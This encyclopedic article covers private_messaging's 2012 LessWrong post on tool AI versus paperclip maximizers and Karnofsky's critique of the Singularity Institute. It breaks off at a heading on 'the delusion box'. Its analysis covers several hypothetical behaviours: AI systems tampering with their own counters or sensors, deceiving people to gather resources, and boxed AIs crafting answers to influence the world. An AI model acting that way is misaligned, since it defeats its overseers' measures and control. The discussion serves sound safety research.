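# "Tool for Maximizing Paperclips vs a Paperclip Maximizer": private_messaging's 2012 Argument about Tool AI

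## Karnofsky's tool AI proposal and the paperclip maximizer

"Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer" is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). A user with the pseudonym private_messaging published it on 12 May 2012, one day after Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* started an argument about what form a very capable AI would take. Some forum members expected an agent, a system that picks the actions that best serve a goal and carries them out. Others thought that people could build a tool, a system that works out plans and shows them to somebody. In the post, private_messaging discussed the forum's stock example of a dangerous agent, the "paperclip maximizer", and claimed that any software people know how to write for maximizing paperclips would instead maximize a number inside itself.

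### The Singularity Institute and its critic

The Singularity Institute was a small research charity. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which writers of the time shortened to SIAI or SI. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013 because Singularity University had just acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, and two organisations with "Singularity" in their names would confuse people (MIRI, 2013).

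Karnofsky summarised the institute's case before criticising it. In his summary, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and will try to make that number as large as possible. (A chess program could score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.) Humans will be unable to stop the AGI from reshaping the world to raise its number. What humans value is a tiny part of what is possible, so a utility function designed without great care will almost certainly lead to disaster. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give the first AGI a utility function reasonably in line with what people want.

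Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute, but it fell outside GiveWell's scope while GiveWell concentrated on areas such as international aid. A new programme, GiveWell Labs, removed that limit. Karnofsky decided not to recommend the institute and explained why only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He wrote that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and few achievements that an outsider could check, and he cited a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the year's budget was $541,080. The rest of his critique consists of three objections to the institute's reasoning.

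Karnofsky's first objection was that switching on an AGI that its makers believed to be Friendly would still end in catastrophe with a probability above 90%, because the outcome would depend entirely on an untested theory. His second objection, which private_messaging took up, concerned tools and agents. It also supplied his remedy for the first, since a system that only displays its conclusions would let people experiment before they trusted any machine to act. His third was that the institute's scenario requires many specific things to all come true. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either right or had received no clear written answer. He put the objection about tools among those without a clear answer.

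### Same calculation, different second step

Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool on Google Maps. As he understood it, the program compares routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask again or ignore the answer. The program as a whole does not maximize any single quantity, so tricking the user would serve no purpose. Its behaviour, like any behaviour, could still be described with a utility function after the fact.

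He then generalized the example into two sets of instructions, where *P* is the quantity to maximize, *D* the data the program already has, and *A* the action it finds.

| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out from *D* which action *A* would make *P* largest | The same |
| Step 2 | Show a person *A*, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well | Carry out *A* |

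Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with a request to prevent human suffering. If the calculation finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases, the agent kills everybody, while the tool lists both plans and its users choose the cure.

According to Karnofsky, neither step of the tool version, nor the two together, instructs the program to maximize anything. He wrote that describing such a program as "wanting" something is "a category error". He allowed that a tool could misread a question and rank a bad option first, but denied that anyone had reason to expect deliberate deception. This claim is narrower than general safety, and it depends on how the two steps are designed. Step 1 searches for an action with a high *P*, while the display in step 2 has to follow fixed rules for clear presentation. His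 argument does not cover a program that also searches for the display with the best effect on *P*. Armstrong pressed him on this point within the week, and Yudkowsky did so in a later reply.

The institute's writers had already discussed question-answering machines under the name "Oracle AI", but Karnofsky insisted that he meant something else. He had encountered two versions of the Oracle. One was an unfriendly AI with its own utility function, which people confine in a "box" and try to control by force. The other had a utility function that made it want to answer helpfully, and he thought such a function would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. His tool had no motivation that people would need to restrain or design correctly. A commenter in Armstrong's thread said that an Oracle has a lasting goal of giving good advice, which could give it a motive to influence things beyond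 the question at hand, while a tool has no goal that lasts beyond the query.

Karnofsky also thought it was natural to expect tools, because practically all software could run as one. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by itself, could instead list its leading answers with a score beside each. It seemed to him, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If programmers can separate those steps from execution in the code, they can leave out the instruction to execute.

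He answered three replies that he had heard in conversation:

- To the suggestion that AGI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this must produce an agent, he replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, stop, and still be a tool.
- Some people worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data for its scores. Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can print that recommendation along with the reasons.
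- Others expected people to build agents anyway, in a race for power. He granted that they might, but doubted that anyone so reckless would stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, and concluded that the right defence would be security measures against such people.

The third answer leaves open whether tools would remain tools in a competitive world, and commenters were quick to criticize it on that point. Karnofsky was irritated that the institute had published almost nothing on the question. Its recommended reading assumed that an AGI would have goals, and one of the papers, by Steve Omohundro, defined AI as having them. The closest thing to a reply he could find was an older essay by Yudkowsky, who argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it did not address the example of ordinary software.

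### The 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of their call and the emails that followed in May and June. On the phone, Karnofsky still used the word "Oracle" for a computer that reports what different actions would lead to. In the emails he spoke of a "Google Maps AGI", and when Tallinn asked how this related to an Oracle, he replied that he thought of it as a form of Oracle. He therefore drew the sharp line between the two only later, in the 2012 critique.

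In an email of 18 May 2011 he wrote the tool out as pseudocode, a sketch in the style of a computer program. The program first turns the user's request into a utility function *U*. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome with *U*, and remembers the best action so far. At the end it reports the winner. With *f* for the prediction function, the calculation is

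*a\** = the action *a* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is largest,

and the program finishes with report(*a\**). Replace that last instruction with execute(*a\**) and the result is an agent.

The later argument refers repeatedly to world models and solvers, and this sketch contains both. The prediction function serves as the world model, which represents the system's surroundings and predicts what actions would do. In a route planner, the world model is the map with its roads, speed limits and traffic. The loop that looks for the best score is the solver, which searches for the highest-scoring action or plan on a defined problem. The route planner's solver is the procedure that compares paths across the map.

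Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what humans and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named that function. Tallinn argued that it would itself have to be a general intelligence to predict the world well, so calling it a function swept every hard problem under "a rug". He feared side effects, such as a machine seizing more hardware to finish a difficult computation. Karnofsky answered that people can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why applying a formula to stored data should affect the outside world. The exchange did not settle this. Karnofsky had described what the function should compute but not how a machine would come to compute it, and Tallinn never showed how a calculation on fixed data would acquire hardware.

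Karnofsky and Tallinn came closer to agreeing on how easily a tool could become an agent. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky replied that such a loop would "probably though not definitely" be easy to add. He had already called his machine enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a greedy or malicious owner than about a stray loop. His claim that a tool would be safe therefore covered only what the program itself would do, not how people would use it.

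By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky could each state the other's position. Tallinn saw a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, both that the first AGI would be such a tool, without side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky still thought a tool was the most likely form for an AGI that arrived suddenly. He thought it even more likely that people working with narrower programs would make the institute's research obsolete first.

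In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky wrote that a tool has "no driving utility function of any kind", but the 2011 pseudocode has a utility function, *U*, in its first line. The two are consistent only if "driving" excludes a function like *U*, which ranks the options for one request but does not affect how the program reports them. The input to *U* is a predicted outcome, which is data the program has computed, and this remains true when the last line says "execute".

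### The paperclip maximizer

private_messaging contrasted such software with the paperclip maximizer, an agent from a thought experiment. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In the more exact version, the agent's utility grows in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent may have limited knowledge and computing power. It only has to prefer, of two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

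If such an agent were intelligent enough, it would invent ever better ways of making paperclips and might eventually convert the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. An explanation on the AI Alignment Forum adds that the agent would not change its goal, because an agent with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome under its current goal.

The example was meant to illustrate two ideas. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* distinguishes the thesis's weak form, that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively, from its strong form, that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way. The second is instrumental convergence. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* explains that gathering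 resources or deceiving people into trust is useful for most goals, so agents tend to do these things whatever their goal is. Paperclips were a deliberately dull choice with no emotional pull, and it was unlikely that anyone would build such a machine. Many readers still thought the story was about a machine that somebody had told to make paperclips, and LessWrong later adopted the name "squiggle maximizer" to discourage that reading.

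Both ideas concern an agent whose goal already refers to paperclips in the world. Neither covers how a programmer would make a goal refer to anything outside the computer. This question is related to wireheading, which means raising one's own measure of success by altering the measure or its inputs, without achieving what it was supposed to measure. A cleaning robot that scores itself by how little dirt its camera sees could reach a perfect score by covering the lens. A true paperclip maximizer would not tamper with its paperclip count in this way, because a false count adds no paperclips.

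### The threads of May 2012

The critique appeared on LessWrong at 4:31 UTC on 11 May 2012 and drew 1,277 comments and a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of more than 300. Within three hours, Paul Crowley had opened five separate threads to keep the discussion manageable. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), his thread on tools and agents, collected 41 comments. Several commenters there argued that tools would not stay tools for long, because trading programs and autopilots already act faster and better than a person who has to approve each step. Another commenter noted that the prediction function was ambiguous. The program might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action, and only the second prediction includes the effect of the answer on its readers.

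private_messaging's post followed at 7:38 UTC on 12 May, some 27 hours after the critique. It has a score of 3 points and 23 comments. The same user posted again that evening, under the title "Practical tools and agents", and got 5 points and 7 comments. Armstrong's thread of 16 May, which defended the institute's worries, reached 49 points on LessWrong.

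## How the post separates a paperclip tool from a paperclip maximizer

private_messaging wrote the post to clear up a distinction that people were arguing about in several threads at once. Parts of it make sense only together with the answers its author gave in the comments. The post compares two systems. One is a program for maximizing paperclips, put together from parts of a kind that programmers know how to write. The other is the paperclip maximizer. According to private_messaging, the two systems maximize different things, and people confuse them because the English phrase "maximize paperclips" seems to fit both.

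### A world model, a counter and a solver

The program starts with a world model, and private_messaging gives it a "god's eye view" of this model for efficiency. The solver can read any value in the model directly, whereas a robot has to work out from camera images where the wire and the machines are. Someone then defines a counter inside the model, a procedure that returns the number of paperclips the model contains. The solver searches for the plan that maximizes the counter's output. Finally, the program either displays the plan or applies it.

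In Karnofsky's 2011 pseudocode, *f* predicted the outcome of an action and *U* scored it. Here the world model corresponds to *f* and the counter to *U*. private_messaging adds an argument about what *U* can refer to. The counter takes in data and returns a number, which matches the paperclips in the factory only as long as the model matches the factory. An observer can compare the counter with the factory floor and see that an action has broken the match, but the program cannot, because it has no second definition of a paperclip that refers to actual bent wire.

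The most concrete illustration in the comments is a journey across terrain from point A to point B. private_messaging would build the solution from two tools. The first perceives the terrain and keeps a map of it up to date. The second looks for the path that minimizes a combination of discomfort, travel time, risk of death and similar factors. In a later edit, private_messaging added that the second tool works only on the map, not on the real terrain.

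private_messaging wrote that a philosopher would imagine a single machine that directly carries out the wish to get from A to B by minimizing some quantity along a path through the real world. The machine would almost certainly subject its passenger to deadly acceleration, or destroy buildings along the way, because the philosopher forgot to rule that out. private_messaging held that nobody knows how to build such a machine, because nobody can break an intention down into parts that are not themselves intentions.

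The path solver has its whole map available at once, in high-level terms, while a self-driving car has to detect the road through sensors. private_messaging thought that nobody could connect the solver directly to the real world, or even to a simulation with fully detailed physics. In such a simulation the car consists of atoms, like everything around it, and it would be too hard to define which motions of atoms make a ride comfortable. A programmer therefore has to choose simplified terms first, and this choice limits what the solver can take into account.

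### Real-world intentionality

In private_messaging's description, the paperclip maximizer "truly loves" real paperclips. It would keep improving its understanding of the world to find out whether its efforts were producing any. It also needs a count, since it cannot observe every paperclip in the universe, but it uses the count as an estimate of the real number. private_messaging sketched how such an agent, unlike the program with the counter, would reason about a change to its own senses. It would expect that altering its sensor-processing module to report more paperclips would lead to fewer real ones. It would therefore refuse this change and any other that broke the link between its count and real paperclips.

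private_messaging called the property that the maximizer has and the program lacks "real world intentionality". Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris is about the city. When a commenter asked what the phrase meant, private_messaging answered that a system would need this property to follow the instruction "maximize paperclips" in its intended spirit. The commenter asked for simpler terms, and private_messaging offered the example of a parent.

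Parents want their children to be safe in the real world and would not settle for falsely believing they are. But private_messaging wrote that the parent's own mind defines "my children" and their safety, and that the parent can only work towards a state of belief. The definitions can also shift. Suppose that a meteorite is about to destroy the family's house, and the only way to save the children is to copy their minds to a distant computer with a scan that kills them. A parent may decide that the copies are still the children and go ahead. private_messaging compared this flexibility with that of people who kill their children and themselves to go to heaven. In both cases, the parent solves the problem by changing what counts as safe. private_messaging concluded that a mind that can update its definitions like this is not secure against its own problem solver.

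The example works better as an explanation of the concept than as a reason to doubt that people have the property. Parents can imagine a drug that would convince them their children are safe while the house burns, and they would refuse it. The burning house and the false conviction are both thoughts at that moment, yet the parent can tell them apart and choose between them. The shifting definitions are a harder problem, because a parent can accept the upload without being wrong about any physical fact.

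### Where private_messaging draws the line

Karnofsky had separated tools from agents by whether their last step was to show a plan or carry it out. private_messaging drew a different distinction, and allowed the paperclip program to have sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that act on the surroundings) and to affect the world with no person in between. Even then, the program would only be raising its counter. In the comments, private_messaging described the difference between the tool and the maximizer as one of goals more than abilities.

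The two distinctions are independent of each other, which gives four kinds of system:

| | Shows its plan | Carries out its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes a number inside itself | A route planner with a screen | The same planner steering a car |
| Maximizes something in the world | A paperclip maximizer that people have confined to answering questions | A paperclip maximizer in control of machines |

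Karnofsky's distinction separates the table's columns, while private_messaging's separates its rows. private_messaging called whether it is wise to apply a solver's plans to the real world "an entirely separate issue", and did not deny in the post that a planner can still kill people by steering a car along a badly chosen route.

The vocabulary made the argument harder to follow. In the post, a program connected to actuators is still a "tool", but in a comment private_messaging followed Karnofsky's usage, writing that solutions are shown if the system is a tool and applied if it is not. private_messaging admitted that "tools and agents" was perhaps not a very clear way to put the distinction, and agreed with a commenter who thought that agents with intentionality needed their own word.

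The table also helps explain private_messaging's claim that a boxed AI that solves mathematically defined problems works like a tool, "not like a caged animal (or a caged human)". An agent whose utility function covers the real world has reasons to build an accurate model, protect the function from corruption and make its outputs affect the world. If people boxed it and only wanted to read its answers, it would write answers designed to have effects outside. The solver has no such reason, and it goes on solving the same problem when somebody disconnects the actuators.

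Karnofsky also believed that a tool would need no restraint, but he based this on the program's last instruction, which is to "report" a plan rather than "execute" it. private_messaging based it on the quantity the solver maximizes. On that view, changing the instruction to "execute" would not turn the program into a paperclip maximizer. The claim about boxes is convincing for a route planner, whose map contains neither a box nor anyone reading the screen. It is less convincing for a solver whose problem includes the computer it runs on, because the box then affects which plans will work.

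### Three plans

private_messaging's test for telling the two systems apart is wireheading, whether a system does it directly or by manipulating its own inputs. According to the post, wireheading is a valid solution to the problem that the tool solves and is not a valid solution to the maximizer's problem. An invented example, which does not come from the post, shows what this means. A machine has to choose one of three plans:

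| Plan | Real paperclips afterwards | Number in the counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Send fake data through the sensors | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Overwrite the counter | 0 | 4,294,967,295 |

The last number is the largest that fits in a 32-bit register, a common size of storage slot in a computer, if the register stores only whole numbers from zero upwards.

The paperclip maximizer compares the plans by the middle column and builds the factory. A tool that compares them by the right-hand column overwrites its counter. If its engineers prevent this, the tool fakes the sensor data. It builds the factory only if they block that plan too, and someone who watched the two machines only under those conditions could not tell them apart.

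"Valid" here has its mathematical sense. A person who wants the side of a square with an area of 9 might write *x*² = 9 and get −3 as one of the answers. That answer solves the equation, but the equation left out the requirement that lengths be positive. In a separate LessWrong discussion about wireheading, a commenter made the same point about a program whose goal is to make an internal test come out true. An action can do this by bringing about the condition the test was written for, by changing the test's inputs, or by changing the test itself. These are the three plans in the table. The commenter stressed that the program would tamper with the test because tampering was the best solution to the goal its makers had given it, not because tampering made it happy. The makers' dislike of that solution would not make it invalid.

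In another exchange on the forum, a commenter explained the difference using two senses of "utility". "UtilityA" is what economists use to try to predict what people will do. "UtilityB" is a mathematical function inside an AI that takes in a description of the world and returns a number. It refers to real things only if a human reader interprets it that way. The commenter argued that a sufficiently capable system that maximizes utilityB will end up modifying the function's inputs, and that no existing AI, whether tool or agent, maximizes utilityA. The commenter also thought it was probably logically impossible for an agent that is part of the world it acts on to maximize utilityA, but gave no argument for this. In the invented example, the right-hand column corresponds to utilityB, and the middle column is closer to utilityA because it measures what the machine's owner cares about.

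The post describes the solver as maximizing "the output of the counter", which fits two designs that lead to different choices in this example. In the first, the solver scores each plan by the number the counter will hold afterwards, so the tool overwrites its counter. In the second, the solver predicts the state of the world after each plan and runs the present counter on that prediction. Fake sensor data and an overwritten counter would then both score 0, because the predicted world contains no new paperclips. This second solver builds the factory, although its score is still a number inside a computer.

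### A tool whose model contains itself

The route planner does not consider editing its map to make a road shorter, because the map contains roads and slopes but not the computer that stores it. Of the three plans, a similar tool for making paperclips would consider only the factory. It could consider the other two only if its world model included its own sensors and memory, and if its solver could search for actions that change them.

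private_messaging expected readers to reply that people could build a tool too specialized to wirehead, and tried to answer this in advance. The tool that people on the forum feared was general enough to design better tools or to improve itself. In private_messaging's view, anyone who escapes the wireheading problem by imagining a narrower tool has forgotten what the argument was about. A program that redesigns itself does need some description of itself to work on, so the answer has force against people who expect danger from self-improvement.

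The route planner, which supports private_messaging's claim that ordinary solvers work on an internal problem, is software that people know how to write. The tool that would wirehead is a general one with a model of itself, and private_messaging did not show how to build it. So the good behaviour of route planners is poor evidence about the general tool, which could find plans that no route planner can represent.

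A program can also be dangerous without a model of itself and without real-world intentionality. In the separate discussion about wireheading, a participant conceded that a program would not wirehead if it searched for solutions inside a simulation that did not contain its own goal. The participant gave the example of a program that designs a virus in simulation and passes the design to an automated laboratory, which releases the virus. Such a program could kill everyone while solving a problem defined entirely inside a computer. The participant set the case aside, saying that worries about AGI were clearly about something else.

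### An unsolved problem

private_messaging concluded that nobody knows how to build real-world intentionality and that it may be impossible. Programmers do not know how to turn a preference about the world into elementary operations on sensor data. Instead, they have one part of a program set up a mathematical problem and another part solve it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, discussed one possible remedy, which is to define an agent's motives in terms of its world model.

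According to private_messaging, humans are not a clear example of the property either. Nobody knows whether people would still care about the real world if they could freely rewrite their own minds, and people already like to manipulate their own inputs with art, pornography and fiction. The evidence from fiction is weak, since people who enjoy a novel about a rescue do not believe the rescue happened. The point about rewriting minds is harder to dismiss, because no human has had that ability.

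private_messaging also had an explanation for why the problem is easy to overlook. Human language treats aiming at things in the world as a basic notion that needs no further analysis, and speakers therefore tend to describe a program that raises a counter as one that wants paperclips. They also run together two unsolved problems in AI. One is general problem solving, the ability to find high-scoring solutions to problems of any kind. The other is real-world intentionality, which would make the score depend on the world itself. People assume that the two are a single problem, or that whoever solves one must also have solved the other. If private_messaging is right that they are separate, better solvers will not automatically lead to a paperclip maximizer.

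In the comments, private_messaging suggested that many arguments about the difficulty of Friendliness, the Singularity Institute's central concern, are special cases of the difficulty of real-world intentionality. A designer who cannot make a program aim at paperclips in the world cannot make it aim at human welfare either. Building the feared agent requires solving the same problem, so an argument that starts with a powerful AI pursuing a real-world goal assumes that somebody has already solved it, on purpose or by accident.

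## The replies under the post and the author's answers

In the comments under *Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer*, private_messaging wrote that the popular model of AI on LessWrong was an "expected utility maximizer", which picks the action with the best average result according to its utility function. private_messaging added that people on the forum defined this function on the real world. A commenter called this "a bit of a misperception" and blamed it on the paperclip maximizer, an example writers used to illustrate how an agent reasons about means and ends.

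### AIXI and other wireheaders

The commenter's main evidence was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of the data it has received, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out the full calculation. The reward at any moment, *r*(*x*), depends only on AIXI's input *x*, regardless of what caused that input. So if AIXI can rewire its own inputs to raise *r*(*x*), it will. Ring and Orseau, whose work Hibbard discusses, proved a similar result for agents that maximize a reward signal.

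According to the commenter, people on the forum already used AIXI as an example of a wireheader and compared it to humans who choose pornography and birth control over sex and offspring. They had also looked for rewards that an AI could not easily fake. One idea was to have the AI search for the factors of given numbers, because a program can check the proposed factors by multiplying them, without outside information. Another was to have it prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof checker built in. The commenter added that Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano had often described a paperclip maximizer as being much of the way to a Friendly AI, because its world model would have to be good enough for it to choose actions by their consequences.

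The commenter was right that private_messaging had oversimplified the forum's views. The technical claim still holds, because AIXI is another system whose goal does not refer to the outside world. In the remark about Friendly AI, the commenter even agreed with private_messaging that the feared agent and the Friendly one share a problem, but did not respond to private_messaging's doubt that anyone can build the feared agent.

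### Two questions about wireheading

Another commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximizer would discount any sensor reading it had falsified itself, although an outsider could still deceive it by hijacking its sensors. Nobody answered the question in the next comment, which was how such an agent defines the true state of the world and tells actions that make its readings less accurate from actions that make them more accurate.

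An example from another discussion on the forum partly answers the question. A chess program receives video of the board from a camera, and it has a button that replaces the video with a picture of a winning position. The program contains the rules of chess and some expectations about its opponent. If it also contains a correct description of the button, it can predict that pressing the button will change the picture but not move the pieces. If it scores the predicted board, it gains nothing by pressing. This works because a programmer can describe a chessboard completely. Nobody has a comparable description of every paperclip in the universe and every way to fake one, so the question is still a good one.

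A third commenter asked why anyone would build tools that often wirehead. private_messaging answered, "Ugh, because we don't know other way to do it?" and added that makers can keep a particular tool from wireheading just by making it less general. In private_messaging's view, this also prevents "foom", the forum's word for an AI improving itself so quickly that humans lose control of it, and people who do not believe in foom lose nothing by the restriction.

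The reply explains why wireheading is rarely a problem for ordinary software, but it doesn't address a tool that can plan across many subjects and cannot reach its own counter.

### Daemons, rifles and gun turrets

A commenter who worked as a system administrator suggested that private_messaging needed another word for an "agent with intentionality", because in their experience people use "agent" for something closer to a daemon, a program that runs in the background without a user directing each step. The commenter also doubted that a world model was a relevant difference. Puppet, a program that keeps servers in the configuration an administrator has described, could already seem "a bit spooky", and the commenter expected administrators' tools to have something like a world model before long. The commenter added that daemons could do harm without intentionality, and that many people already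 considered high-frequency trading systems, which buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, unfriendly.

Someone then mentioned the AK-47, a rifle that keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger. The administrator classed it as a tool and suggested that the corresponding daemon would be a gun turret that fires when it senses movement. The reply was that these labels depend on what people are used to: a rifle that reloads itself would look like a daemon to someone from the age of muzzle-loaders, while the turret would be just another land mine to the owner of a squad of self-driving tanks. The administrator agreed that the scale was "a gradient, not entirely discrete", and compared it to the programming language C, which once counted as high-level and now counts as close to the machine.

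The administrator still proposed one difference between a daemon and an independent agent: an agent would have to think up new ways of optimizing. This was probably not enough to make something an agent, and people who write compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) were probably already working on it. The administrator would not have trusted a tool to decide alone whether a shortcut that loses information was good enough. MP3 encoders, which shrink music files by discarding detail, had worked well only after ten years of listening tests on humans.

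private_messaging replied that the distinction was about goals more than abilities. This is a good answer to the argument from the gradient. The steps from musket to tank squad add abilities such as reloading, aiming and driving, and a machine could acquire all of them while it still worked on an internal problem. The trading example is harder to dismiss if the question is which machines are dangerous, but private_messaging had treated that as a separate issue.

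The administrator's comment came up again in *Tools want to become agents*, a later thread about whether a tool AI would recommend plans that turn it into an agent. One participant thought a trading system was no more of an agent than a shotgun rigged to fire when somebody opens a door, since such systems follow simple instructions very fast. The administrator replied that the example was only meant as a daemon, a tool that people trust to run by itself. Another participant asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's distinction but less of one for private_messaging's, since a solver maximizes the same thing whether or not a person has to approve its decisions.

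### The Roomba and the intentional stance

Another commenter described the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as responding to collisions and drops with preset movements, some of them random. It can detect a jammed wheel, and smarter models return to their dock when the battery runs low. A sensor measures the dirt underneath, and the robot spends longer on dirty patches. But it stores no estimate of how clean the room is, so it cannot wrongly register the room as clean. It sweeps until its power runs out, and its owner comes back to a cleaner floor. The commenter imagined a paperclip robot that works the same way, wandering around and folding any wire it finds, with no concept of "enough paperclips".

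Two commenters corrected facts about the Roomba. One had a Roomba that stopped sooner in small rooms than in large ones, and reasoned that it must compare its running time with some measure of the space. The other cited a 2010 interview with Nancy Dussault Smith of iRobot, which makes the Roomba. The Roomba estimates the size of a room from the longest distance it can travel without interruption. It might therefore finish too early in a large room if furniture keeps it from ever getting a long run.

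Even after the correction, the Roomba fits neither half of private_messaging's contrast. It has no cleanliness score to maximize, so it cannot wirehead by raising one, and it does not have clean floors as a goal either. It works because its designers chose movements that suit one narrow job, so we can learn little from it about how a general planner would behave.

The commenter concluded more broadly that the difference between agents and tools lies in how people describe a system. Calling something an agent means adopting the "intentional stance" towards it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. People playing against a chess computer do this when they ask what a good player would do next, which is far easier than tracing the machine's circuits. In the commenter's own example,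 people say that a print spooler, the program that manages a printer's queue, "wants" to send every document to the printer. They treat it as a sealed box with a utility function printed on the outside. Whether the box contains a world model is partly a detail of construction, and the commenter considered that question separate from whether people want to live with the results.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, later recommended a similar approach to AI safety. Instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents", people should ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system as one, given what they know about it. Rohin Shah mostly agreed in a comment, but thought that jbkjr understated how far the stance falls short of what AI alignment needs.

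private_messaging's advice elsewhere in the thread amounts to a reply. People should study how existing software works, because the phrase "paperclip maximizing" compresses too much. An observer who described both the tool and the maximizer as wanting paperclips would discover the difference only after the tool had tampered with its counter. Predicting this requires opening the box, so private_messaging's distinction is about more than the observer's choice of words. The Roomba commenter is right, though, that people who have to live near a machine care about what it does, whatever its goal refers to.

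### A definition that humans fail

The longest exchange concerned the phrase "real world intentionality". A commenter said that if this was the only difference between a tool and an agent, private_messaging should explain it. Private_messaging answered by contrasting the "spirit" of the instruction to maximize paperclips with what existing tools do. The commenter objected that this was circular, because it relied on the distinction between tools and agents, which itself relied on real-world intentionality.

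private_messaging asked whether the commenter had seen an addition to the answer, the example of the agent that refuses to alter its own senses. private_messaging also conceded that "tools and agents" might be poor words for the contrast, but saw few alternatives. The objection is correct about the first answer. The addition avoids the circularity because somebody could look for the behaviour it describes without first deciding what counts as an agent. It does not explain how to build a machine that behaves this way.

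After private_messaging gave the example of the parents, the commenter then asked whether the phrase just meant desiring something and also desiring that it hold in the real world, and whether humans would still be agents if the universe were a computer simulation. private_messaging replied that humans do not seem to have the property in any case. They have a "blacklist" of solutions they regard as wrong. People with bad lists have fewer children, so the better lists survive through selection rather than being produced by reasoning. private_messaging also claimed, without giving evidence, that successful reproduction depends on false ultimate goals, namely religion, and that these work only on people of lower intelligence.

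The blacklist resembles how engineers stop a paperclip tool from faking its sensor data or overwriting its counter. On this account, humans are solvers whose bad plans are blocked, and the blacklist may omit a plan that none of their ancestors could have tried. But the account is hard to reconcile with the example of the parents, of which private_messaging had written, "This is real world intentionality". It also goes further than the post, which left open whether humans have the property.

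Someone in the exchange, apparently private_messaging, added that humans are agents by definition but need not have every attribute that people expect of agents. In the last reply, a commenter asked why the distinction was worth making if even humans failed it. The commenter suspected that whether people call something an agent depends on whether they think about it with the parts of the brain that evolved for understanding other people. Using them works well for humans, but only sometimes for robots and software.

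private_messaging could have answered that a property can be worth defining even if nothing has it, and that the lack of a human example supports the post's doubts about building it. The argument becomes less reassuring, however. Humans have built factories and fought wars, and if they did so with only a problem solver and a blacklist, a machine without real-world intentionality might also be able to do great damage.

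### The same goal, ordered or programmed

Under Karnofsky's critique, a commenter asked people to explain the difference between a tool and an agent without using either word. The commenter suggested that an agent has its own goals, which in humans come from evolution, while a tool has goals that someone else has set. This distinction might work for people but seemed to fail for machines, because it was unclear what separates a tool that somebody orders to reach a goal from an agent that somebody programs with the same goal.

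Other commenters replied with Karnofsky's distinction between showing a plan and carrying it out, under which it doesn't matter whose goal the plan serves. A tool would answer "What's the quickest route to get to my house?", while an agent would carry out "Take me to my house."

Elsewhere, a request for a mathematically precise definition drew two more proposals. The first was that a tool has to wait for human input before it acts. This would make Google's web crawler an agent, because it collects pages automatically. The second was that an agent chooses each action based on what its model predicts will result from choosing it. Under this definition, a program that waters plants whenever its model indicates that no rain has fallen would be a tool, even though it acts without human input. A third participant thought the question was about intentionality, a topic in the philosophy of mind,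 and warned that there may be no deep theory that tells agents from tools if no sharp boundary separates intentional states from other states.

private_messaging's view suggests another answer to the original question. If the ordered machine and the programmed one use the same counter in the same way, they maximize the same thing, and neither is a paperclip maximizer.

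## Whether the argument holds: goal tampering and the danger of displayed plans

Research on agents that tamper with their own goals can be used to check two parts of private_messaging's argument. The first is that any general paperclip program people can build would raise its own count by the easiest route, including fraud. The second, which private_messaging suggested more than argued, is that a program without real-world intentionality poses no threat to the people who read its plans.

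### The delusion box

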